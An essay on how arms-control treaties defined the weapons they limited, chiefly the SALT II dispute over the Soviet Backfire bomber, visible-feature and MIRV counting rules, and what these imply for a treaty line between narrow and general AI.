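# How treaties define what they limit: arms-control disputes from the Backfire bomber to the line between narrow and general AI

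## What treaties must define, and the line proposed for AI

Arms-control treaties limit classes of things, such as long-range missiles, heavy bombers or certain kinds of radar. The parties have to agree on what belongs in a class before they can count its members, and that can take longer than agreeing on the number. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over whether one Soviet aircraft, the Backfire, was a heavy bomber. They also argued over whether the missile that NATO called the SS-25 was a new weapon or an upgrade of an old one, and whether a radar in Siberia was for tracking satellites.

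Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would need a similar line. States would restrict general AI, meaning systems that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks, but still allow narrow AI, meaning systems built for, and capable of, one task or a small family of tasks. They would need to settle who classifies each system and by what test. No treaty has yet tried to draw that line for AI, but nuclear negotiators worked on a similar problem for about forty years, and what happened to their definitions is fairly well documented.

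### The treaties, 1972 to 2026

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The SALT II negotiators had agreed on the main numbers by November 1974, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. Each side would be limited to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with a lower ceiling of 1,320 on systems carrying multiple warheads. Some definitions were still unsettled a year later, when American papers attached to the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) listed the meaning of a "heavy" missile among the unresolved issues and the definition of a cruise missile as a passage to insert. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev did not sign the treaty until 18 June 1979.

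Neither country ratified SALT II. Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1981 the United States announced that it would not ratify. Both governments said they would keep to the limits as long as the other did, and they largely did so until 27 May 1986, when Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would stop. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) lists the SS-25 among the Soviet violations he cited. The disputes over SALT II therefore arose under a text that the two sides were only politically obliged to observe. Steven Miller, who taught defence studies at MIT, pointed out in *SALT Shakers* (1985) that Moscow would not discuss compliance while Washington refused to ratify.

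The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I, in 1991, cut long-range forces to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads a side, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. It expired in December 2009. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, lowered the limits to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The warhead figure still depended on a counting convention. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that the parties counted the actual warheads on missiles but counted each deployed bomber as one warhead.

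New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. Russia says it will respect the old ceilings for as long as the United States does, while Donald Trump wants a "modernized" treaty, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Much of the change Washington wants is in which weapons the treaty covers. American officials complain that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and they also want the next agreement to cover Russia's novel long-range systems and China's arsenal. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable for the dialogue, according to Reuters'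 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### What the negotiators were counting

A ballistic missile is a rocket whose engines burn for the first few minutes of flight. Its payload then coasts and falls towards the target along an arc. The warhead is the part that explodes. It travels inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. One missile can carry several reentry vehicles, each aimed at a different place.

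SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, uses range and weight to define legal categories of missile. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. The negotiators chose that figure because it is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can deliver, including its reentry vehicles, the device that aims and releases them, and its decoys and other aids for getting past defences. It is a rough measure of how much a missile could carry, regardless of its current load. A "heavy" ICBM has a greater throw-weight or total launch weight than the heaviest of the light ICBMs that either side had deployed on the day of signature.

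SALT II gave neither side a right to send inspectors, so each relied on national technical means: its own satellites, its radars, and its interception of the other side's radio signals. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal things from it. This limited the definitions the treaty could use, because neither side could verify a distinction that only the weapon's owner could see. START I and New START later added inspections and data exchanges, which allowed finer distinctions.

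### Five ways to define a class

SALT II alone contains an example of nearly every method available.

| Test | Use in SALT II | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| A list of named items | The American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev are heavy bombers | An exam that allows three listed models of calculator |
| Capability | So is any future type of bomber that can do their job in a "similar or superior" manner | A pool that opens its deep end to anyone who can swim 50 metres |
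| Visible features | An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type drops out of the class if observable differences show that it cannot do the job | A bus lane open to any car with a taxi light on its roof |
| A measured number | A missile is new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differs from that of older missiles by more than 5 percent | A size limit for cabin baggage |
| Declared purpose | Launchers "used only for testing or training" fall outside the main ceilings | Low-tax diesel for farm tractors |

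The first three rows all concern the same class. A list is clear when the treaty is signed but doesn't cover aircraft designed later, so the negotiators added a capability clause. They left the hard part, the criteria for judging capability, for the two sides to agree on later in the Standing Consultative Commission, the US–Soviet body set up in 1972 to settle questions of interpretation and compliance. They also allowed aircraft to be excluded from the class based on features a satellite could photograph.

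Declared purpose is the weakest of the five on its own, because a launcher used for training one year can be used for war the next. The drafters seem to have known this, and added that neither side would significantly increase its number of test and training launchers or convert any of them into ordinary ones. START I still used this method. The U.S. Department of State's *Definitions Annex* to that treaty sorts heavy bombers by their armament or purpose, with separate categories for "test" and "training" bombers.

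Each of these tests is a stand-in for the real concern. The American negotiators were worried about a new generation of more dangerous Soviet missiles, and they used diameter as a test because they could measure it. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a survey from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule whose wording does not match its purpose, either because the drafters misunderstood the technology or because the technology has since changed.

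### Permit the tools, restrict the general systems

A program that only reads chest X-rays is narrow AI. Most people would call a model that drafts contracts, writes software, interprets photographs and plans a journey general AI, but states would dispute where the general range begins. Classifying AI is also complicated in a way that classifying missiles never was, because many products that do one job run on a foundation model, a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A product may therefore look narrow even though it runs on a broad model.

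In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should block artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and build other things instead. According to the *Keep the Future Human* website, the danger lies in systems that combine high intelligence with generality and autonomy. "Tool AI" would stay legal, and Aguirre expects most of the benefits to come from it.

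The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of what an agreement could look like, and it is not anyone's negotiating position. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes to cap the computing power used to train a model and to restrict research that would make general models more capable. It includes carve-outs, or written exceptions, for safe systems with a specific application, such as self-driving cars.

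Their draft would also create a Coalition Technical Body to authorise activities, keep a list of approved training methods and adjust the scope of what counts as dangerous. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee it, and each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. If the technical body ruled that an American military model was general, the American government could block the ruling. This makes the design more like the old Standing Consultative Commission than a court. The draft's starting presumption, however, is stricter than SALT II's. Under SALT II, a new type of aircraft stayed outside the capability clause until the two sides had criteria for including it, whereas Scher and colleagues would presume that any unauthorised development over their limits aims at superintelligence.

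Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers and image recognition. But they are wary of narrowing it, because a treaty that prohibited only machine learning might push researchers towards new methods that fall outside the wording and produce the same result. That would be definitional gaming, which means designing, labelling or interpreting a system so that it counts as permitted while keeping what the drafters meant to limit.

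Broad definitions have already caused trouble for much less ambitious efforts. In 2017, New York City's council created a task force to examine the city's use of automated decision systems. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, recounts that the task force got stuck on how much that phrase should cover, with one city agency objecting that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. After eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems deserved oversight. Existing specialist terms don't readily solve the problem. LawAI counted 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI and found that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

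### Why armed forces would care where the line falls

States are more willing to limit weapons they can do without. Military value matters more than any other factor in whether they want a limit, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of attempts since ancient times by the Washington think tank CNAS. Clarity also matters, because states need to know what they and their rivals may do. The ban on lasers that blind permanently does well on both counts. The rule is easy to state, and armies lose little by obeying it because they may still use "dazzlers", which blind people only briefly.

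A line between narrow and general AI would have neither advantage. Its wording is in dispute, and it would forbid some of the most useful systems. A multi-domain military model, meaning a foundation model adapted for several functions such as intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and cyber operations, appeals to a general staff because it does many things. Each government would have a reason to interpret "narrow" generously for its own systems and strictly for its rival's. Proving to a sceptical rival that a military model can do only one thing would also be awkward, because it means letting outsiders find out what the model can do. CNAS observes that openness that reassures an adversary can also expose one's own weaknesses.

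### Three kinds of dispute

Writing when the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of cheating, Miller carefully distinguished between disputes over treaty terms that people tend to group together as cheating.

Some disputes come from loopholes in a treaty's text. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, but an agreed statement attached to it exempted radars for tracking objects in space. When the Soviet Union built a large radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, and said it was for tracking satellites, Miller doubted the explanation but also thought the text was defective. More evidence about the radar would not have fixed the clause. The parties had to rewrite it, and he suggested an amendment that would let each side have exactly one such radar in its interior. Vague wording also causes disputes, and negotiators sometimes choose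 it deliberately. SALT II let both sides encode the signals from their missile tests unless the coding impeded verification, and let each side judge when it did. Both wanted to keep the right to encode, and a more precise rule would have forced the Americans to reveal what they could intercept. An AI treaty that exempted "application-specific" systems without specifying how to treat applications that run on a general model would have a similar gap.

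In other disputes the text is clear and the parties disagree about the facts. Miller classed the SS-25 dispute as one of these, because both sides accepted the 5 percent rule but differed over the measurements. Information can settle such a dispute. In the mid-1970s the Americans suspected the Soviet Union of building missile silos that SALT I did not allow, and Moscow supplied information showing that the structures held no missiles. Two governments might likewise accept the same test for general AI and still disagree about how a secret model would score on it.

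The remaining kind concerns a promise made outside the treaty text. The Soviet Union gave its assurance about the Backfire in a unilateral statement, a declaration made by one party alongside the treaty. According to NTI, it called the aircraft a medium-range bomber and said it did not intend to give it the ability to operate at intercontinental distances. If Moscow had later changed its mind, Washington could have complained but would have had no article of the treaty to cite. A 1984 report by a presidential advisory committee listed 17 instances of alleged Soviet cheating. Some of its complaints concerned "breaches of unilateral commitments", cases where Moscow had changed its stated military plans, and Miller did not count those as treaty violations. A government would be giving the same kind of assurance if it declared, in a letter accompanying an AI treaty, that its new military model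 was for logistics only.

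## Definition by capability: the Backfire bomber

The Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was a Soviet twin-engined bomber with wings that swept back for high speed. An American satellite photographed one at a factory in Kazan in August 1969, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, and Soviet units put it into service in 1974. Its size alone made it hard to classify. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a case study by an American air force colonel, gave its weight as 270,000 pounds. That is more than twice the weight of the FB-111, an American medium bomber, and nearly two-thirds that of the B-1, a heavy one.

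The "heavy bomber" label mattered because SALT II put heavy bombers under the same ceiling as long-range missiles. The ceiling was due to fall from 2,400 to 2,250 in 1981, and the Soviet Union already had to scrap between 200 and 250 weapons to get under it. It would have had to scrap one more for every Backfire that counted as a heavy bomber.

### Four clauses and a gap

SALT II, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), defines heavy bombers in Article II, paragraph 3. A type of aircraft counts as a heavy bomber if it meets any one of the definition's four clauses.

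| Clause | Aircraft it covers | The Tu-22M in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Named types | "Currently", the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev | Absent from the list |
| Comparable types | "In the future", types that can carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior" to the named ones | Already in service for five years |
| Cruise-missile carriers | Types equipped for cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft with a warhead) that can fly more than 600 km | Carried missiles of shorter range |
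| Ballistic-missile carriers | Types equipped for air-launched ballistic missiles with a range above 600 km | Carried none; neither country had any |

Neither the list nor the capability clause covered the Backfire, because it was an existing aircraft that the negotiators had not named. Washington could hardly have added it later as a comparable type, because the criteria had not been settled and Moscow would have had to agree to them.

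Both governments knowingly left the Backfire out of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) quotes General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had argued that the aircraft's capabilities were "similar or superior to those aircraft which both sides agree are heavy bombers". The treaty applies almost the same test, but only to future bombers.

Under the cruise-missile clause, the Backfire would have counted as a heavy bomber, whatever its own range, if the Soviet Union had equipped it for missiles that could fly more than 600 km. The Heritage Foundation put the operational range of the Backfire's missiles at about 150 nautical miles (280 km), though their maximum range may have been much longer. In late 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, noticed that the exemption the United States wanted for conventionally armed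 cruise missiles would create a loophole, because it had no reliable way to tell whether a missile under a Backfire's wing was conventional or nuclear. Carter gave up the exemption, and the clause covered both.

### Working out a range from photographs

American analysts could not measure the Backfire's range directly, so they estimated it in stages. By the mid-1970s their best satellites could show details smaller than 30 centimetres. Analysts measured the fuselage and compared it with aircraft whose dimensions they knew, such as a Tupolev-95 on the same airfield. They used the outside dimensions to work out how much space there was inside and, from that, how much fuel the aircraft could hold. They then calculated the range from the amount of fuel, using assumptions about how efficient the engines were and how the crew would fly.

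Estimates of the Backfire's range depended heavily on how much fuel it was thought to carry. Several early studies, by American manufacturers, the Royal Air Force and the US Air Force's own technical division, had produced similar and fairly long ranges. But The Space Review reports that they all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines had the thrust of an improved version of the Soviet supersonic airliner's engine, and that the aircraft had ideal aerodynamics. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. The CIA, which had hired the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to help with a new analysis, dropped those assumptions because of fresh intelligence that is still secret, and got a much shorter range.

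Two journalists at the magazine *Flight International*, Bill Sweetman and Doug Richardson, showed how much an estimate of the Backfire's fuel capacity depended on where its tanks were. In 1977 they traced a grainy published photograph of the aircraft and drew up plans from it. They reasoned that the thin outer wings could not hold much fuel, and that the tanks could not run all the way forward to the cockpit because the aircraft would have gone out of balance as it burned the fuel. They estimated the capacity at 50 tonnes. A Tupolev fact sheet that Sweetman saw in 1992 gave 54. Croker's table of technical data, drawn from reference works and the defence press of the 1970s, has 150,110 pounds, or about 68 tonnes, which is a quarter too high.

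The next assumption was the flight profile, meaning the aircraft's height and speed. A jet flies furthest when it cruises high and below the speed of sound. The Backfire appeared to be designed for flying low through air defences and making short supersonic dashes, both of which burn fuel quickly. The Air Force's case assumed high, subsonic flight. Analysts also had to decide whether the crew would return. Studies over several years concluded that the aircraft could barely cross the United States without refuelling if it flew high and landed in a third country instead of returning.

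In 1976, the CIA and the State Department estimated the Backfire's range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles (about 6,500 to 7,700 km), while the Air Force estimated it at 5,400 (10,000 km). The figure that emerged after the Cold War was about 3,700 (6,800 km), which was close to the bottom of the CIA's estimate and made the Air Force's almost 50 percent too high.

Each side suspected the other of skewing its estimates. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, argued that the newer model's larger wing gave it more range and that a bigger factory meant more bombers. CIA analysts replied that the larger wing also created more drag and that the extra factory space might be for maintenance. A McDonnell Douglas engineer later told Sweetman that Keegan had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless its team changed its results, and that the company refused. Press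 reports in 1976, in turn, accused the CIA of slanting its analysis to suit the administration's policy. That August, a naval officer on the intelligence staff wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

Knowing the Backfire's exact range would not have settled its classification, because SALT II sets a range threshold for intercontinental missiles (5,500 km) but none for bombers. The Heritage Foundation wrote that a strategic bomber was commonly understood to be one that could fly roughly 3,500 nautical miles without refuelling. The Backfire met that standard even on the CIA's lowest estimate of 3,700 nautical miles. But if the bomber has to return to base, that range gives it a radius of at most 1,850 nautical miles (3,400 km), well short of the 5,500 km between the two countries. An analyst could therefore accept the CIA's number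 and still defend either label, depending on what "the mission of a heavy bomber" included. The treaty's drafters never specified that, which seems to me the more serious fault in the definition.

### A capability that could come back

Early Backfires had a refuelling probe, a pipe on the nose for taking on fuel from a tanker aircraft in flight. The National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessment, concluded that refuelling would considerably increase the aircraft's intercontinental capability even if the lowest performance figures were right. The Soviet Union later agreed not to equip the Backfire for refuelling, but the probe could easily be refitted. Anyone who defines a class by capability has to decide whether to count what a machine can do today or what it could do after a small modification. The drafters of a rule on general AI would face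 the same choice.

The Soviet Union had few tankers to refuel the Backfire in flight. SALT II mentions 31, converted from Myasishchev bombers. The Heritage Foundation put the number at 45 to 50 and warned that a new tanker was coming. But a tanker fleet takes years to build, and its crews have to practise refuelling in the open. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, and Paul Warnke, his chief arms negotiator, told the Senate in November 1977 that they were confident of detecting any pairing of tankers with Backfires.

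Most of the U.S. intelligence agencies expected Moscow to upgrade the aircraft or deploy suitable tankers before it assigned any large number of Backfires to missions against the United States, and those steps would provide warning. The Air Force, the Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed, arguing that the Soviet Union could use the aircraft against the United States as it stood, whenever it chose.

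### From a spoken assurance to a written one

Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks, tried to raise the Backfire in 1973, but Henry Kissinger told the delegation to drop it. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the ceiling of 2,400, but their published statement did not mention bombers. Kissinger told reporters immediately afterwards that the Backfire and the FB-111 did not count as heavy bombers. Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the talks, objected as soon as Kissinger got home, and Kissinger then let the delegation argue that the Backfire was a heavy bomber. The Soviet draft of February 1975 omitted the Backfire, while the American draft of March included it.

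The American delegation could not agree on how to define "heavy bomber". By May the working group on definitions was quarrelling so bitterly that the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, ordered his staff to stop trying. Johnson had seen the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagree about the Backfire's range and had concluded that the American case was weak.

A strict capability test was also risky for the United States. In the first round of talks, the Soviets had wanted to count as strategic any weapon that could hit the other side's homeland, which would have included American aircraft based in Europe. The Americans had worked to keep those aircraft out of the count. State Department officials thought the United States would lose far more than it gained by reopening the subject to include the Backfire.

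At Helsinki in July 1975, Brezhnev personally assured Ford that the Backfire could not be used against the United States. The Americans wanted more than his word, and in January 1976 Kissinger took a proposal to Moscow to exempt the 120 Backfires already built and count all later ones. The Soviet side rejected it. Kissinger then offered a trade, which he described in a telegram to Washington, *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*. The Soviet Union would deploy no more than 275 Backfires through the end of 1982, and the United States would put cruise missiles on no more than 25 surface ships. Both limits would be in a separate five-year agreement, so neither side would have to call the Backfire a heavy bomber.

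Kissinger also asked what flight profile the Soviet range figure was based on. A Soviet general only repeated the official guarantee of a "maximum operational" radius of 2,200 to 2,400 km. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, assured Kissinger that the Politburo would never count the aircraft, because its backers had promoted it there as a regional attack weapon. Brezhnev did not reject the trade outright that evening, but the talks ended without a deal. In Washington, the Pentagon also objected. A further American plan failed in Moscow, and Ford gave up on a treaty for the election year.

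Carter's team cared more about protecting American cruise missiles than about counting the Backfire. After a meeting in May 1977, Vance and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, sent every outstanding issue except the Backfire to the Geneva delegations. They kept that one for themselves and Dobrynin. That September Gromyko read out an assurance in English. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* reproduces it. He said that the aircraft had a radius of action of 2,200 km and that the Soviet Union did not intend to make it capable of intercontinental operations, by refuelling or any other means. He also said the Soviet Union would not raise the production rate.

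American officials then drew up twelve further assurances to seek, which Vance reportedly found so ridiculous that he left them to a deputy. In April 1978 Vance asked for a constant production rate, a ban on basing the aircraft in forward positions and restrictions on training flights. Gromyko rejected parts of the package. American officials also considered building a comparable bomber, and in September 1978 Carter told Gromyko that the United States reserved the right to do so.

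The production promise still did not specify a rate. In early 1979 the State Department's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership* informed Moscow that Washington would put the rate at 30 a year and expected the Soviet side not to contradict it. At the Vienna summit that June, Brezhnev read out his statement and promised to keep to "the present rate". Carter asked him to confirm that this meant 30. Gromyko refused to answer, and the argument continued the next day, when Carter warned that it could wreck the summit. Brezhnev then confirmed the figure aloud and called it another Soviet concession.

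Brezhnev's written statement of 16 June 1979 closely follows the text that Gromyko had read out in 1977. It calls the Tu-22M a medium bomber and contains the same promises about range, refuelling and production, but it omits the 2,200 km radius of action that Gromyko had given. Brezhnev promised not to increase the radius in a way that would let the aircraft strike American territory. Because he did not state the current radius, each government could measure any later change against its own estimate. Carter declared that the commitments were essential to the treaty. When the Americans added that any significant improvement in range or payload would break them, the Soviet government answered that American interpretations did not bind it.

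### An intercontinental bomber or a regional one

Critics thought the treaty had failed to count an intercontinental bomber. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that the Backfire could carry about as much as the Myasishchev, which was on the treaty's list. Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's last defence secretary, had written that Backfires could cover virtually all of the United States on one-way missions, and could also return home if they used Arctic bases and refuelled. The usual reply was that one-way missions were far-fetched. But American plans for the B-52 also had crews landing abroad, in countries such as Turkey, instead of flying home, so on this point the critics were asking for the same standard to apply to both sides.

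A panel of the House Armed Services Committee expected some 400 Backfires by 1985, enough to add 25 to 30 percent to the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver. The panel regarded the assurances as irrelevant because they would restrain the aircraft only in peacetime.

Defenders of the treaty pointed out that the Soviet Union had divided the aircraft about equally between its long-range air force and its navy, and had assigned them to attack ships and targets around the edge of Europe and Asia. Pentagon officials working on SALT called the Backfire either the world's best medium bomber or its worst heavy one. The Soviet Union already had enough missiles to hit every important American target more than once, so sending its best anti-ship aircraft on one-way trips across the Arctic would have wasted them. Satellite photographs supported this view as more Backfires entered service. According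 to the Space Review account, the Soviet Union neither deployed them as strategic bombers nor built up its tanker fleet.

On the evidence, the defenders were right about how the Soviet Union meant to use the aircraft, but it could do more, as the critics said. The treaty's capability clause should have favoured the critics, since it classifies aircraft by what they can do. In practice the two governments excluded the Backfire because of its role, then left role out of the definition they wrote. Croker quotes a European complaint that "while a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans". America's allies were within range on every estimate, and the exclusion did nothing for them.

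Brezhnev's side promise did little to help the treaty in the Senate. The exclusion of a bomber that could reach America was easy to explain to voters, few of whom could follow an argument about throw-weight. In November 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee accepted the exclusion and rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and each FB-111 as half, but it wanted Moscow to agree explicitly that Brezhnev's statement was legally binding. A draft report by the Armed Services Committee called the statement false, because Brezhnev had promised not to give the Backfire abilities that American officials knew it already had. The full Senate never voted on the treaty, so the demand for a binding promise lapsed.

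### Thirty a year

Senator Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, had wondered whether a 31st or 32nd aircraft in a year would be grounds for abandoning it. American photographic analysts later found a smaller excess, counting 30.5 Backfires coming out of production between July 1982 and July 1983. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, told Congress that the Soviet Union had evidently built slightly more than 30 a year until 1984. He listed this apart from the four actions he called violations of the Soviet commitment to SALT II. The extra half an aircraft had no military importance, but the count shows that the Americans could monitor a production promise closely once it specified a number.

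It is unclear whether Brezhnev's promise to keep building Backfires at the existing rate held production down. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside experts whom the Ford administration had asked to reassess the CIA's evidence, predicted 500 Backfires by 1984. The actual number was 235. But the forecast was too high even for the existing rate, and nobody has shown that Moscow planned to exceed that rate, so the shortfall isn't evidence that the promise limited production.

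Brezhnev had also promised not to extend the Backfire's radius so that it could strike the United States. In February 1985 a presidential directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), found that the Soviet air force's temporary deployments of Backfires to Arctic bases in 1983 and 1984 were inconsistent with that promise. Soviet naval Backfires had been using the same bases since 1975, four years before he made it.

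Moving a bomber north brings more targets within reach without changing how far it can fly. The American reading had some support in the text, because Brezhnev had also ruled out giving the aircraft an intercontinental capability "in any other manner". But Vance had asked for a ban on forward basing in 1978, and the absence of one from the final statement counted against that reading. The directive based its finding on the American estimate of the radius. The Soviet figure, which might have served as a common baseline, was no longer in the text by Vienna.

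The dispute over the Backfire, or Tu-22M, returned in START I. The United States again asked to count it as a heavy bomber, the Soviet Union again refused, and they settled on another Soviet promise made alongside the treaty. The official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* sets out the terms of the Soviet declaration of 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union would not give the Tu-22M an intercontinental capability in any manner, including by equipping it for refuelling. It would have no more than 300 in the air force and 200 in the navy, and could not exceed one limit by staying below the other.

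This declaration was a better promise than Brezhnev's because it included the numbers, so no one had to ask for them at a summit, and because it limited the number of aircraft rather than the production rate. It was still "politically binding". According to the American analysis, international law does not govern such a commitment, a state can leave it without legal penalty, and the other side's remedy is a political response.

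The limits were also high. Together, the two ceilings allowed slightly more Backfires than the Soviet Union and Russia ever built, which was just under 500 by the time production ended in 1993. The United States made a matching declaration about nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, which it had also refused to include in the treaty. It promised to deploy no more than 880, which was more than it had or planned to have.

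## Definition by visible features and counting rules in SALT II

The Backfire's range depended on how much fuel it held, which satellites could not see. They could photograph silos, submarines and the outsides of aircraft, so the SALT II negotiators based their definitions of most other weapons on what was visible. SALT I had already done this to some extent by limiting launchers rather than missiles or warheads, partly because each side could monitor launchers, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained. Satellites could find a fixed silo but could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. SALT II also limited the quality of weapons, partly through counting rules and partly by requiring each side to build visible differences into similar weapons so that the other could tell them apart.

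### Bombers that no longer bomb

Under a type rule, once a state has tested or equipped one weapon with some capability, every weapon of that type counts as having it. SALT II applies this rule to bombers by counting every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type as a heavy bomber, whatever job it does. A state that wants to exclude some of these aircraft from the count has to make them visibly different.

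The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* calls for "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform the mission in question. The other side must be able to check these features by national technical means. A painted stripe would not qualify, because the aircraft could still drop bombs. Removing the bomb-release electronics would prevent that, but a satellite could not see the change. Removing the bomb-bay doors and plating over the opening would meet both requirements.

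The 31 Soviet tankers converted from Myasishchev bombers would have counted, because the Myasishchev was on the treaty's list. The two sides agreed that Moscow would give the tankers functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, and that Moscow could choose the alteration. The treaty never entered into force, so the deadline never applied. START I later put most of the Myasishchev fleet in a separate category of "former heavy bombers", under its own limit. Three Soviet aircraft converted to carry oversized parts of the space shuttle did not fit that category either, according to the official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, and the negotiators wrote an agreed statement just for them.

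The negotiators treated the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, more leniently. Its design was essentially the same as that of the Tupolev-95, another bomber on the list, so the same logic would have required visible alterations. SALT II instead classifies Tu-142s "in their current configuration" as a different type and exempts them from the rule on observable differences. The Soviet Union could keep improving the Tu-142 for anti-submarine work, and the exemption set no precedent for later decisions. The problem recurred in START I, which excluded purely maritime bombers unless they shared a heavy bomber's design. The Tu-142 did, so the negotiators again exempted it by name. Neither treaty contains a reason related to what a satellite could see, and the exemption looks more like a bargain than a result of the test.

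For some aircraft the treaty set a lower standard and accepted any externally observable difference, whether or not it affected what the aircraft could carry. A B-52 without cruise missiles would still count as a heavy bomber, and the only question was whether it also came under the tighter ceiling of 1,320, which covered missiles with multiple warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The United States later added a curved fairing where the wing meets the fuselage on B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet analysts could tell which aircraft to count.

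An aircraft's shape is linked to its function, so a photograph can be evidence of what the aircraft does. Software has hardly any such link, because the same racks of computers can run a narrow model or a general one.

### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

Negotiators used the abbreviation MIRV, for "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle", for warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. SALT II limited launchers of MIRVed missiles, but an observer could not see how many warheads a missile in a silo carried. The negotiators got round this by reasoning from flight tests, which both sides could watch:

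1. A type of missile counts as MIRVed once its owner has flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if the owner has also tested it with one.
2. A type of launcher counts once its owner has "developed and tested" it for launching such a missile. A single launch is enough, and so is a single MIRVed missile sitting in a silo.
3. Every launcher of that type then comes under the 1,320 ceiling, except those for testing and training.

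The negotiators also anticipated a way round the separate limits on how many warheads each type of missile could carry. During a test flight, the device that aims the reentry vehicles could simulate releasing one, and the owner would learn almost as much as from a real release. The treaty therefore caps the number of these manoeuvres at the number of reentry vehicles allowed for that type of missile.

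The Soviet Union accepted most of this scheme in Geneva in the autumn of 1976, but asked for special treatment for two missile fields, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine. Fred Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that the two fields had 180 launchers between them, all of the type the Americans associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Some held SS-19s and others held the older, non-MIRVed SS-11, but American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each. Soviet negotiators said that most held non-MIRVed missiles.

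The final treaty counts all 180 launchers as launchers of MIRVed missiles. If the Soviet statement was true and every silo was loaded, at least 91 of them held missiles without MIRVs. That is about 7 percent of the 1,320 ceiling, and 11 percent of the 820 places the treaty allowed for launchers of land-based MIRVed missiles. The Soviet Union lost this part of its allowance because it had put two kinds of missile into silos that looked alike. In return, neither side had to prove what was in any particular silo. To avoid the same problem in later construction, the treaty required each side to make its new or substantially altered launchers for MIRVed missiles look different from launchers for other missiles.

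START I kept the same approach, and it overcounted American weapons too. The Navy had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but had not cut out their missile compartments. Each submarine therefore still counted as having 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece, according to the Congressional Research Service. This added 768 warheads that were not on board to the American count, about an eighth of the limit of 6,000. To remove the launch tubes from the count, the Navy would in effect have had to destroy the submarines.

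### Cruise missiles and pilotless aircraft

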